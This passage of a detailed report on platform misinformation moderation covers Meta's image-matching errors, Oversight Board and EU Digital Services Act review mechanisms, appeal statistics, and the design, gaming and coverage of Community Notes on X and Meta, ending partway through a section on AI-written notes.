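This removes one conflict of interest but may create another. Users choose which certified body hears their dispute, so a body that depends on fees has a reason to seem generous to them. The Act tries to limit this risk by forbidding any link between reviewers' pay and the outcome of a case, and by requiring the regulator to withdraw certification from a body that is no longer independent. Coimisiún na Meán's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* records that the Irish regulator certified the centre until September 2029, and certified a second Irish body, Impress Dispute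 Resolutions, in May 2026. The centre's decisions on misinformation, described below, don't look like attempts to attract complainants.

### A cartoon in the wrong bank

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment. The cartoon imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a figure on the ground. Meta removed it in January 2022, when it had only three views and nobody had reported it.

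The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the removal to a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images that Meta's reviewers have already judged. Software turns each image into a string of data called a hash and looks for posts with a matching one. For each bank, Meta chooses what happens after a match, such as deleting the post, adding a warning screen, or protecting an approved image from removal. Meta can set a bank to search old posts as well as new uploads, which is presumably how it found a comment from 2020.

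A reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank for criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank, but the rule did not prevent the error. When the user appealed, Meta kept the comment down and changed its reason from support for a dangerous organisation to incitement to violence. It accepted that both reasons were wrong only after the Board chose the case.

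By then Meta had removed the same cartoon from other people's posts. Users appealed 215 of these removals, and Meta's reviewers decided 210 of the appeals, or 98%, in the user's favour. Each successful appeal restored one copy, but the cartoon's entry stayed in the bank, so the software still treated it as forbidden.

Meta monitored its image banks for entries with many successful appeals, and the cartoon triggered an alert to the engineering team around the time of the removal. The cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board brought the case to Meta's attention. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told anyone who was able to review it.

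Meta fully answered 24 of the Board's 26 questions and partly answered the other two. One of those two was about the accuracy and error rates of the banks, the most important subject in the case. After a lengthy process, Meta also worked out how many copies it had removed, but it barred the Board from publishing the number, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the quality of the system. The public knows only that the Board thought the number significant, even for a company of Meta's size.

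The Board's ruling was binding, but it overturned a removal that Meta had already reversed. Its recommendations mattered more, but Meta was free to reject them. The Board asked Meta to recheck banked images that attract many successful appeals, set a time limit for removing wrong entries, and publish the banks' error rates for each policy.

*Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, contains Meta's replies. Meta agreed in part to the recheck and described an "appeals circuit breaker" that suspends a banked image after a small number of successful appeals if the ratio of successes to failures is high enough. Some teams already had this, and Meta expected more to adopt it. Some established banks also pulled out heavily appealed images within 48 hours for possible review. Meta declined to set one time limit for all banks. It also refused to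 publish the error rates, arguing that figures for one component could confuse people because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. That concern is a better reason to publish more figures, including one for mistakes that survive every step, than to publish none, particularly after a case in which the later steps failed for at least a month.

The result of a successful label appeal has to reach the matching system. If an author shows that a fact-checker's article is wrong, the other labels that rest on it (about 139 at Meta's European average) are wrong too, and the system should suspend all of them while somebody checks. If the author wins because the post quoted the claim in order to rebut it, the other labels may be right, and only that post should lose its label. An appeals process therefore needs to record why each appeal succeeded. This takes little work compared with hearing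 the same appeal 215 times, and it also helps people who never appealed.

### What Meta asked about Community Notes

Meta can also put policy questions to the Board. In November 2025 the Board accepted one about Community Notes. Users write these notes, and Meta shows one only if enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta asked which factors should lead it to exclude a country when it expanded the system abroad, and how to weigh them.

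Meta asked the Oversight Board a narrow question about expanding Community Notes. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, notes that Meta did not ask whether its fact-checking programme worked, or whether notes were better than fact-checks.

The Board had little evidence about Meta's own notes. Meta gave it broad statistics in confidence, including the numbers of contributors, notes written and notes published, and the average time raters took to reach agreement. Meta said it planned to release detailed data like that available from X, but had not yet done so. The Board relied mostly on research about X and warned that the findings might not carry over to Meta's platforms, which differ in size, users and how posts spread. So the opinion sets conditions for expansion and makes no finding on how well Meta's notes work.

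| Situation in the country | The Board's advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave out of the initial expansion until Meta proves that it can protect contributors | The state could identify and punish people who write or rate notes |
| Major election with serious risks to its integrity | Do not introduce notes before or during it if Meta's safeguards are inadequate | Misleading notes could appear, and accurate ones could arrive after people vote |
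| History of large disinformation networks | Leave out at first | Organised accounts could manufacture agreement |
| Crisis or long-running conflict | Do not introduce | Delay is dangerous, and notes about a group could lead to violence |
| Languages that Meta cannot support | Delay | Some groups could not take part |
| Several overlapping social divisions | Extreme caution | Two large groups might agree on a note because both dislike a third |
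| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave out | Too few kinds of people could contribute |

The Board told Meta to give more weight to harm that notes might cause than to harm they might fail to prevent. By that test, exposing a contributor to the secret police is worse than leaving a false post without a note. The Board also asked Meta to report every six months during the initial expansion, giving its criteria and evidence of how it had applied them to each country.

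The Board did see benefits in notes. A note adds information without reducing a post's reach or putting a strike on the account, and it may be the only context available where there are few fact-checkers. In a repressive country, notes might even let people challenge the official version of events, as long as contributors stay anonymous. But the Board objected that Meta could not yet show that its protections worked. For example, Meta said it keeps contributors' records separate from their user profiles, but did not explain the technical design in enough detail for the Board to judge whether a government could connect the two. Meta also had no provision for changing or suspending notes in a crisis.

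The Board also found a gap in the procedure. People could appeal a fact-check on their posts but not a note, even if the note was inaccurate or distorted their meaning. Meta told the Board that it was exploring a way for people to request more ratings of notes on their posts. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, they can now fill out a form so that different contributors can review the note. The note stays up during the review and comes down if those contributors agree that it is unhelpful. This is closer to independent review than an appeal to the fact-checker who wrote the rating. But the new reviewers judge whether the note is helpful, and the person who wrote the post may want somebody to decide whether it is true.

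### Meta's answer, and sixteen countries

Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated on 5 June 2026, lists the recommendation as "implementing in part". Meta promised to update the Board on its progress and on "any criteria we consider". Those criteria "may include a risk matrix", a table that scores each country's dangers. The Board had asked for the criteria themselves and for evidence of how Meta used them. Meta could keep its looser promise without explaining why it had included a particular country.

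Meta announced its Latin American test on 9 September. The Oversight Board (2026) responded the next day that its risk factors "certainly exist in some of the countries" on the list, and that it had not yet received the first report it had requested. It wanted Meta to study the results in the United States and make them available before expanding. It also objected to using notes as a reason to end fact-checking, because Meta had told the Board that the two served different purposes. Meta has confirmed that if the tests go well, it will consider "transitioning away" from fact-checkers there.

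Meta followed the Board's advice in one respect by testing before any launch. It also left out Brazil, its largest market in the region, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*. But some of the dangers begin before any note appears. The 16 test countries include Nicaragua and Venezuela, which the research group Freedom House has for years rated "Not Free", and the Board had recommended Freedom House's rankings as a guide. People there can already sign up to contribute, and a government that wants to know who is correcting its claims will want the records of a test as well as those of a finished product.

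Nobody outside Meta can say how well the American programme works, but its output is small. Mündges counts about 50,000 notes published in the United States in a year and a half, roughly a thousandth of the number of fact-check labels in the EU in 2025. Mündges attributes most of the gap to the lack of automatic matching, since each copy of a noted post has to go through the whole process again. Meta's September page describes a partial form of matching, in which software finds identical or nearly identical posts within the same app and Meta adds the note to them if enough raters agree that it belongs there. This is slower than automatic matching, but raters judge each match before the note is added, which might have saved the Colombian cartoon.

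The Board can order Meta to restore a cartoon but not to keep its fact-checkers, hold back from Nicaragua or publish its data, and those choices affect far more posts.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

EU law requires platforms to explain and review their decisions. Four parts of the Digital Services Act correspond roughly to the four safeguards, though none was written specifically for misinformation labels.

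Article 17 requires a platform to give the user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its rules. The statement must include what the platform did, the facts it relied on, the law or rule it applied, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. A "False" label that lowers a post's ranking clearly comes under this article. A label with no other effect is a harder case, because the article covers restrictions on visibility and a label alone may not restrict anything.

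Under Article 24, platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Sekwenz's 153 million statements about synthetic media came from it. The database is the closest thing Europe has to a shared audit log, and researchers can use it to see which rules a platform invokes, how often, and whether software made the decision. But it does not contain the posts, so researchers cannot use it to tell which labels are wrong.

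Article 20 lets users complain to the platform for free. The platform must have qualified staff supervise the decision and must not decide solely by automated means. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its original decision without undue delay. Otherwise, it must explain why it did not and tell the user about options outside the company. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform has these duties even if it hired someone else to judge the claim. If Meta's automatic rejection of fact-check disputes after 14 days applies in the EU, it is hard to reconcile with Article 20.

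Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act provides for the outside dispute bodies. A body normally has 90 days to decide, and up to 180 for a highly complex dispute. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the body cannot impose a settlement, and the user can still go to court at any stage. The platform may refuse to take part if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved.

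That exception makes sense as protection against repeated complaints, but it works poorly with matching because a wrong verdict on one widely copied picture might produce hundreds of disputes. The Act has no procedure for combining them into one decision that covers every copy. Meta's handling of the cartoon had the same weakness.

### Appeals Centre Europe's caseload

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. Users and organisations submitted more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within the centre's scope and had enough information to proceed. The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. It made more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

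Of these decisions, 7,378 (72%) were defaults, which the centre may issue in the user's favour, without judging the content, if the platform does not send it within 30 days. Most defaults concerned suspended accounts, and platforms often said they could not find the content or sent something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. A default decision does not establish whether the platform was right, and the platform can ignore it.

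In the other 2,907 cases the centre reviewed the content. It disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them (59%) and agreed in 1,193.

Misinformation was among the five policy areas that people challenged most often, but it led to relatively few reviewed decisions. The centre reviewed 310 complaints that a platform had left misinformation up. It agreed with the complainant in 96 of them (31%), compared with 63% of all complaints about posts left up, so it was a good deal more cautious about calling posts false than about calling them hateful. Only 12 reviewed cases involved posts removed as misinformation, and all 12 had the same outcome. The centre almost certainly sided with the platform in each, because its highest reported overturn rate for removals in any policy area was 65%.

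None of those figures concerns misinformation labels. Until March 2026 the centre did not accept disputes about posts that a platform had restricted without removing, for instance by demoting them or adding a warning screen. A publisher whose article Meta had rated "False" and demoted therefore could not have used the centre for most of the period. Such publishers may be able to now, and the next figures should give some idea of how many do.

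Compliance is the weakest part of the system. Article 24 requires platforms to publish the share of these decisions that they implement, but the centre does not receive consistent information about what happens after it rules. Three civil-society groups concerned with hate speech, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought cases that led to more than 1,000 decisions. The centre knows of only a handful that platforms implemented. The platforms rejected the rest or did not respond.

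Some complaints have succeeded. Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture about three months after the photographer complained, and TikTok told the centre that it had carried out a decision in favour of a suspended Romanian user. In March 2026, however, International Media Support, a media development organisation, complained about a TikTok video in which somebody had used AI to replace a newsreader's words about Russian missiles. The centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

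Requiring platforms to send reviewers the disputed content is more urgent than making rulings binding, since reviewers cannot judge a post they never see. After that, platforms could at least give a public reason whenever they reject a decision. Binding rulings are not an obvious remedy, because they would give a private organisation, paid by the case, the final say short of a court over what millions of people can post.

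### How a 5% error rate becomes a 51% overturn rate

The centre's 59% is an overturn rate and, like the 58.6% in *Mathews*, a poor measure of how often the original decisions were wrong. A hypothetical example shows how much an overturn rate can differ from the error rate.

Suppose a platform applies 10,000 labels and 500 are wrong, an error rate of 5%. Of the 500 people with wrong labels, 200 appeal, as do 190 of the 9,500 people with correct ones. A reviewer who makes no mistakes would overturn 200 of the 390 appealed labels, an overturn rate of 51%. The other 300 wrong labels would stay up because nobody contested them.

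If e is the error rate, w the share of wrong labels that people appeal and r the share of correct labels that they appeal, then a perfect reviewer's overturn rate is:

ew / [ew + (1 − e)r]

Here e is 5%, w is 40% and r is 2%. Platforms usually publish the overturn rate but not w or r, and without those nobody can calculate e from the overturn rate.

| Example (10,000 labels) | Wrong labels | Wrong labels appealed | Correct labels appealed | Overturn rate | Wrong labels left up |
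|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 200 | 190 | 51% | 300 |
| Four times the errors, but people with wrong labels appeal less | 2,000 | 200 | 190 | 51% | 1,800 |
| Same errors, but many more hopeless appeals | 500 | 200 | 1,900 | 10% | 300 |

The first two platforms would publish identical appeal statistics, although one makes four times as many mistakes. The third might only have made appealing easier, so that ten times as many people with correct labels appealed. Its overturn rate would drop to 10%, about the same as Meta's rate for Facebook appeals in Europe, with no change in the accuracy of its labels. A platform could therefore lower its overturn rate by encouraging appeals against correct labels.

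Case selection and the counting of defaults also distort the real figures. More than a third of the centre's reviewed decisions came from the three hate-speech groups, which chose posts that they thought broke the rules and won 68% of the time. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), which covered the period to August of that year, reported that more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions had gone against the platform. If defaults were counted the same way, the figure for the following report would be 88%, mainly because platforms failed to send the content.

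Overturn rates are more useful when the appeals all concern copies of the same content. All 215 appeals in the Colombian case concerned one picture and one decision, so the 98% success rate was strong evidence that the decision was wrong. Five appeals still failed, and Meta had to reverse those removals later.

### The yearly audit

Someone with wider access has to measure the error rate, and the independent auditors required by the Digital Services Act are one candidate. Article 37 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an audit at least once a year. Platforms must give auditors access to all relevant data and to company premises, far more than the Oversight Board or Appeals Centre Europe can demand. The auditors check whether the company meets its duties under the Act and its commitments under EU codes of conduct. If their opinion is not fully positive,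 they recommend changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain what it will do instead.

The company chooses and pays its auditor. The Act limits this conflict of interest by barring fees that depend on the audit's result and excluding firms that have recently sold the company other services related to the matters under audit. The Act also sets no maximum error rate for labels, which is a more basic limitation. An auditor can confirm that a platform gives reasons, has a complaints system and puts qualified people in charge of it, even while the platform is applying thousands of wrong labels.

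Auditors could close much of that gap by drawing labels at random and having independent reviewers judge them, much as election officials check a sample of paper ballots. In the example above, the error rate was still unknown after 390 appeals. A random sample of 400 labels would contain about 20 wrong ones, giving an estimated error rate of 5%, plus or minus about two percentage points.

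## Community Notes: a published rule and public data

The notes that Meta is testing in Latin America follow a model that Twitter, now X, launched in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Users write short corrections to posts they consider misleading, other users rate the corrections, and software uses the ratings to select the corrections that X shows under the post. Neither X's staff nor professional fact-checkers give a verdict. X also publishes the software and the ratings, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the selection, which nobody outside Meta could do with its fact-checking programme.

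In the pilot, Twitter showed the notes with the most helpful ratings, so whichever side had more raters decided which notes appeared. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) describes how contributors rated their political allies' notes as helpful and called their opponents' posts misleading. Twitter then adopted a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree.

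To join Community Notes, a person needs at least six months on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. New contributors can only rate notes. They earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match each note's final status. This keeps out vandals, but it also rewards people for guessing what other raters will decide.

Every note starts with the status Needs More Ratings and may move to Helpful or Not Helpful. X shows only Helpful notes to everyone. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed the 1.9 million notes in X's data up to March 2025. Of those that called a post misleading, 12% were Helpful, 3% were Not Helpful and 85% were Needs More Ratings. The name of that last status is a little deceptive, because it also covers notes that many people have rated without agreeing.

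### The scoring rule

A rating of Helpful counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The software tries to predict every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

People who rate nearly everything Helpful have high leniency. A viewpoint is a positive or negative number that the software infers from who tends to agree with whom, so nobody has to declare a political party. When a rater's and a note's viewpoints have the same sign, the last term is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note's helpfulness score is the support that the other terms don't explain.

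According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X shows a note when its helpfulness score reaches 0.40, its viewpoint score lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. X recalculates the scores every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

An invented example shows why support from one side does not get a note published. Suppose the overall average is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and each rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. As ratings accumulate, the scores approach these values:

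| Who rates the note | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, all Helpful | 0.80 | 0 | Shown |
| The + side says Helpful, the − side Not Helpful | 0.30 | 0.50 | Hidden |
| Only the + side, all Helpful | 0.13 | 0.67 | Hidden |

The formula fits every rating in the second row exactly (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for one side, and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the other). The score would stay at 0.30 even if the first side outnumbered the second ten to one.

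In the third row, the ratings alone cannot show whether people liked the note for its quality or for its politics. The software penalizes large scores five times more heavily for helpfulness than for viewpoint, so it attributes most of the support to viewpoint. It would still do so with ten thousand more raters from the same side.

Twitter designed this system for American politics, with a single scale running from one side to the other. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the scale worked elsewhere by comparing the viewpoint scores with the politicians that people on X follow. In all 13 countries they studied, including Japan, Brazil and Poland, the scale matched the main political divide. In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative viewpoint score, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members had a positive one.

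### Why ten good ratings are not enough

The penalty also makes a note wait for more ratings. Laprevotte shows that if k people rate a note, and their ratings average r after subtracting the overall average, leniency and viewpoint, then:

score = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Every note in effect starts with about nine ratings of zero. A note's average rating can be 0.6, above the 0.40 threshold, but with ten ratings it scores only 0.32 and stays hidden. It needs 18 ratings to be shown, while a note averaging 0.5 needs 36 and one averaging 0.8 needs nine. A note averaging exactly 0.40 is never shown, however many ratings it gets.

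Without the extra nine in the denominator, three friends could publish a note within a minute. But under this formula, a Helpful rating can lower a note's score. Suppose a note with 18 ratings averaging 0.6 has just reached the 0.40 threshold, and a contributor who rates almost everything Helpful then rates it Helpful too. After the subtraction for leniency, that rating might be worth only 0.3, which would lower the note's score to 0.396.

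The greater harm is to notes that people like but few see. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that failed only the 0.40 test. About a third of them would have passed if ratings of the same quality had kept coming. But among the notes old enough to judge, 44% received no further ratings from qualified contributors after the first day, and 69% received none after the third.

### Publishing by precedent

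Under Laprevotte's alternative, X would show a note if the ratings behind it were at least as strong as those behind five notes X had already published. The comparison would use four measures for each side of the viewpoint scale: total support, total opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. The note would have to match or beat each of the five earlier notes on all eight measures.

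Three more conditions guard against mistakes. A note fails if its evidence is no better on any measure than the evidence for a note that X has rejected as Not Helpful. It needs total support worth about eight typical ratings, and it must still qualify after one strongly unfavourable rating is added. Because the support from each rating is added together, another favourable rating can never count against a note.

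Laprevotte tested the rule by running it on the public record of 857,256 notes written between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026 and comparing the results with what X had done.

| | X | Precedent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notes shown | 91,670 | 105,019 |
| Notes shown by this system only | 22,596 | 35,945 |
| Helpful share of ratings on those notes, from randomly assigned raters | 86.5% | 85.8% |

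The two systems agreed on 69,074 notes, and the precedent rule published these a median of 0.9 hours earlier. The quality figures come from ratings that X collects by showing contributors random notes, which avoids the bias that arises when people choose what to rate. By that measure, the extra notes were about as good as those only X showed, but not as good as X's notes overall (90.8%).

The rule helps notes that lack ratings, but does much less for notes that only one side likes, since it still requires evidence from both sides. It has been run only on old data. About 34% of the extra notes it admitted early no longer qualified by the time X would have fixed their status. Replaying old data also cannot show how people would have rated a note once everyone could see it, and those ratings matter a great deal.

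### Criteria and audit log in one

X publishes its criteria as code that anyone can download, along with a log of the notes, their ratings, their changes of status and readers' requests for notes. It releases the data after 48 hours (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Gaming Consensus*).

Outsiders can therefore repeat the calculation. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did so, a randomly chosen Helpful note outscored a randomly chosen other note 92% of the time, which is close but not perfect agreement. X's live system has other scoring modules besides the main formula, including one from late 2025 that can publish notes with fewer ratings. In Laprevotte's rerun of the main formula, only 59% of the notes that X had published met both the helpfulness and the viewpoint conditions. Someone whose post receives a note therefore cannot expect to check the decision with a simple calculation.

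Researchers often need the post to judge whether a note was accurate, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could no longer retrieve the posts behind about a sixth of the notes. Because of the 48-hour delay, researchers also cannot check a decision while a false story is still spreading.

Even so, outsiders have learned things that platforms would be unlikely to announce. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) tracked 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their Helpful status and disappeared.

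The number of ratings jumped as soon as a note appeared. Contributors with views similar to the writer's tended to add support, and those with opposing views tended to add criticism. Chuai and colleagues calculated that the contributors with opposing views played a large part in making notes disappear. Notes were more likely to disappear if they concerned health or politics, or if the post came from an influential account or a left-leaning author.

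Ratings alone cannot show whether a note that disappeared was accurate, so the 30.2% is not an error rate. Some of those notes probably deserved to go, and continued rating lets the system correct itself. But the extra ratings come disproportionately from people with a reason to care about the post. A note that won agreement among a fairly small group then has to win it again when the post's supporters are also rating.

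### Closed copies at Meta and TikTok

Meta and TikTok, which calls its version Footnotes, also adopted the bridging method. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that neither company gives researchers access to its data or algorithm, so they had to study X's code instead.

In the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta says that the number of users needed for consensus depends on who they are and how many of them usually disagree. This summarizes bridging accurately, but nobody can test a note against it. X, however, publishes its threshold of 0.40, so an outsider can work out how far a hidden note fell short.

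In November 2026 Meta had still not released the X-style data it had promised. It was publishing only a page with links to about 40 helpful notes from the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, found a fuller data feed behind that page and used it to collect 6,519 notes from the month before the US midterm elections.

Mantzarlis's collection excludes notes that Meta did not show. Outsiders can therefore see what Meta's raters approved but not what they blocked, and they cannot look for groups of accounts that vote together. The Oversight Board thought Meta's defences against such groups needed checking through continuous data reporting, which the page of links does not provide.

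### How an author can contest a note

On X, the author of a noted post can ask for additional review. X says its staff cannot edit notes, so any change has to come from contributors. Anyone can also report a note that breaks X's rules. X does not remove a post merely because it has a note.

Meta notifies authors when a note appears on their post. Authors, including those outside the United States, can object that the note is irrelevant or unhelpful. On both X and Meta, continued rating can remove a note without a request from the author, but only until the note's status is fixed. X fixes the status two weeks after the note is written, and Meta does so two weeks after publication.

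On both platforms, the review is more a second vote than an appeal, because no one has to answer the author's argument or give a reason for keeping the note. An author who can prove that a note is false still depends on raters from both political sides looking at the proof. Only post authors can use the review, so a contributor whose accurate note remains hidden can only wait for more ratings.

Neither procedure helps with a note that X never published. In October 2025, a contributor drafted a note claiming that an MSNBC video of a crowd in Boston was from 2017, but the video was from that month's "No Kings" protest. Contributors never approved the note, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, as the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Raters have to see drafts, and some readers will mistake a screenshot of a draft for a verdict.

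### Organised raters

The bridging rule makes it hard for a single faction to publish a note. Blocking one is easier, because a note near the threshold can lose its status after a few hostile ratings.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, identified five accounts that worked together during Britain's 2024 general election. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. They also submitted notes arguing that the posts needed no correction, sometimes in identical words. Notes on these posts lost their Helpful status more often than usual. Some of the group's arguments were right, and some of its attempts failed. Nobody has established who ran the accounts because contributors are anonymous.

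Other campaigns have recruited raters openly. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra, whose owner had claimed on X that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A corrective note became Helpful about three hours after its writer proposed it. The owner then asked the channel's more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note not helpful, and about a day later it lost that status. The journalists found at least 20 similar requests from that channel and one other. The timing is consistent with the appeal having caused the change, but they could not show that it did.

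To test how much of this the system can withstand, Truong and colleagues at Indiana University simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes of known quality, and ran the ratings through X's code. When every rater rated every note and opinions were not polarised, the software hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With a more realistic pattern, in which most people rate few notes, it hid more than 40%, even though every rater was honest.

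They then added raters who deliberately marked down notes they knew to be good. A minority of 5–20% could suppress the notes it targeted. In the worst runs, where about 12% of raters did this consistently, the software hid every helpful note and published only unhelpful ones. X filters out people whose ratings often disagree with a note's final status, but the filter failed in those runs because the bad raters had shifted the consensus used to judge them.

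These percentages come from simulated raters who behaved as the researchers assumed, so they are not forecasts for X. On a system with over a million contributors, 5% would be more than 50,000 people, but a group does not need that many if it concentrates on a few dozen notes, as the five British accounts did. Laprevotte's tests on X's data also suggest that a few accounts can be enough. Under X's current system, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted. Adding the precedent rule cut this to 5.6% but raised the share of targeted notes that five accounts could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%.

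Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford and X, found that coordinated accounts could also get weak notes published, and X has since changed its system to counter this.

Indicator (2025) reported in February that Elon Musk, who bought the company in 2022, also thought Community Notes were "being gamed". He may have been right, given the campaigns above. But an owner could also say this because he dislikes a note, and Musk can change the software. The open code at least gives outsiders a chance to notice a change that favours him.

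Musk's posts rarely carry notes, but this is weak evidence of special treatment. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, about 3% of his posts with a proposed note received one rated Helpful, compared with 14% for ordinary accounts and below 0.1% for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Divisive accounts on both sides get few notes because the two sides seldom agree about them.

### What requiring agreement costs

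In June 2026, a rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. The Associated Press's automated feed had posted some candidates' totals 60 seconds before the others, and someone had taken a screenshot in between. Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival. County records were public, and a federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration called the claim false.

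DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, used X's public data to find 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the claim, and X showed none of them. Most had plenty of ratings, so requiring fewer would probably not have led X to show them. Raters on the two sides disagreed, and under the bridging rule a disagreement about a documented fact has the same effect as a disagreement about an opinion.

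Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, in each of four countries, election notes were less likely to reach Helpful status than notes overall from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

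The share was 39% for notes about scams, frauds and impersonation. Few people have a political reason to defend a scam. People may write worse notes during a campaign, so the lower election figures alone don't prove that good notes were lost. But the Los Angeles case suggests that accurate notes account for at least some of the gap.

During the 2024 US campaign, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, found that 209 of 283 misleading election posts on X (74%) had accurate notes that X was not displaying (Fortune, 2024). Fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes from the last three days of the campaign reached Helpful status (Poynter, 2024).

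Coverage was no better two years later. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found in October 2026 that 93.1% of the false claims about the midterm elections in its sample carried no note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 13 posts had notes, which implies a sample of just under 190. NewsGuard chose the posts because it had judged them false, so the figure measures missed falsehoods but not mistaken notes. At least four of the false claims came from Musk, and none of those had a note.

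Meta's notes cover different content from its old fact-checks. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% of the debunked posts on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York.

Meta replied that its programme is young and that on a given day it labels twice as many American posts with notes as it did with fact-checks. This is hard to reconcile with the scale of its fact-checking labels in Europe, because Meta publishes only about 240 notes a day in the United States. Its fact-check figure may exclude copies of posts, but nobody can check this without the data.

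About a quarter of the notes that Mantzarlis collected before the midterms concerned American politics. Some corrected politicians, whose claims Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to review. Many others added unnecessary context or opinion instead of checking facts. Volunteers write about what interests them, so they may miss the most damaging falsehoods.

### Accuracy, spread and trust

Published notes are mostly accurate. In a 2024 study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of a set of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Mohammadi and colleagues found substantial agreement between contributors and professional fact-checkers across the research they reviewed, and found that contributors often flag a post first. Some of the notes' accuracy comes from fact-checking organisations, since about one note in twenty cites one, and the proportion is higher on sensitive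 subjects.

The bridging rule causes both the high accuracy and the poor coverage. It protects people from wrong labels but leaves most false posts unlabeled. That tradeoff may be reasonable for a platform that also penalizes accounts, but Meta attaches no penalty to a note and so has less need for such caution.

A note reduces sharing after it appears. In X's own experiments, people who saw one were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post, and later studies found that reposts fell by roughly half. Authors also delete noted posts more often. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in early 2025 half of Helpful notes appeared more than 15 hours after the original post. One of the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed estimated that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by then. If a note halves the remaining spread, it prevents about a tenth of the total. This fits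 with other research in the same review, which found that the launch of Community Notes did not substantially reduce overall engagement with misleading posts.

In experiments, readers trust a note more than a flag that calls a post misleading without saying why. The explanation may matter more than the fact that volunteers wrote it, because Truong and colleagues cite research in which people regarded lay volunteers as less legitimate judges than experts. However, after a note appears, replies to the post contain 13% more anger and 16% more moral outrage, and the increase is larger for political posts.

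## AI-written notes that human raters approve

Community Notes relied on volunteers to both write and rate notes, and many false posts never got one. In September 2025 X began admitting AI note writers, automated accounts that draft notes for people to rate. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li et al., 2025), written with co-authors from X, had set out the principle that software may write notes alongside people but only people may rate them. A year after X began admitting AI note writers, software was writing more than half of the notes X displayed.

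### Checks, quotas and feeds

Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can register an AI writer, as long as the account is not already a Community Notes contributor. The writer first submits trial notes that raters never see. X's engineers Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe three automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes:

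- At least 48 of the notes must have links that open.
- A classifier must find at least 49 of them free of harassment and abuse.
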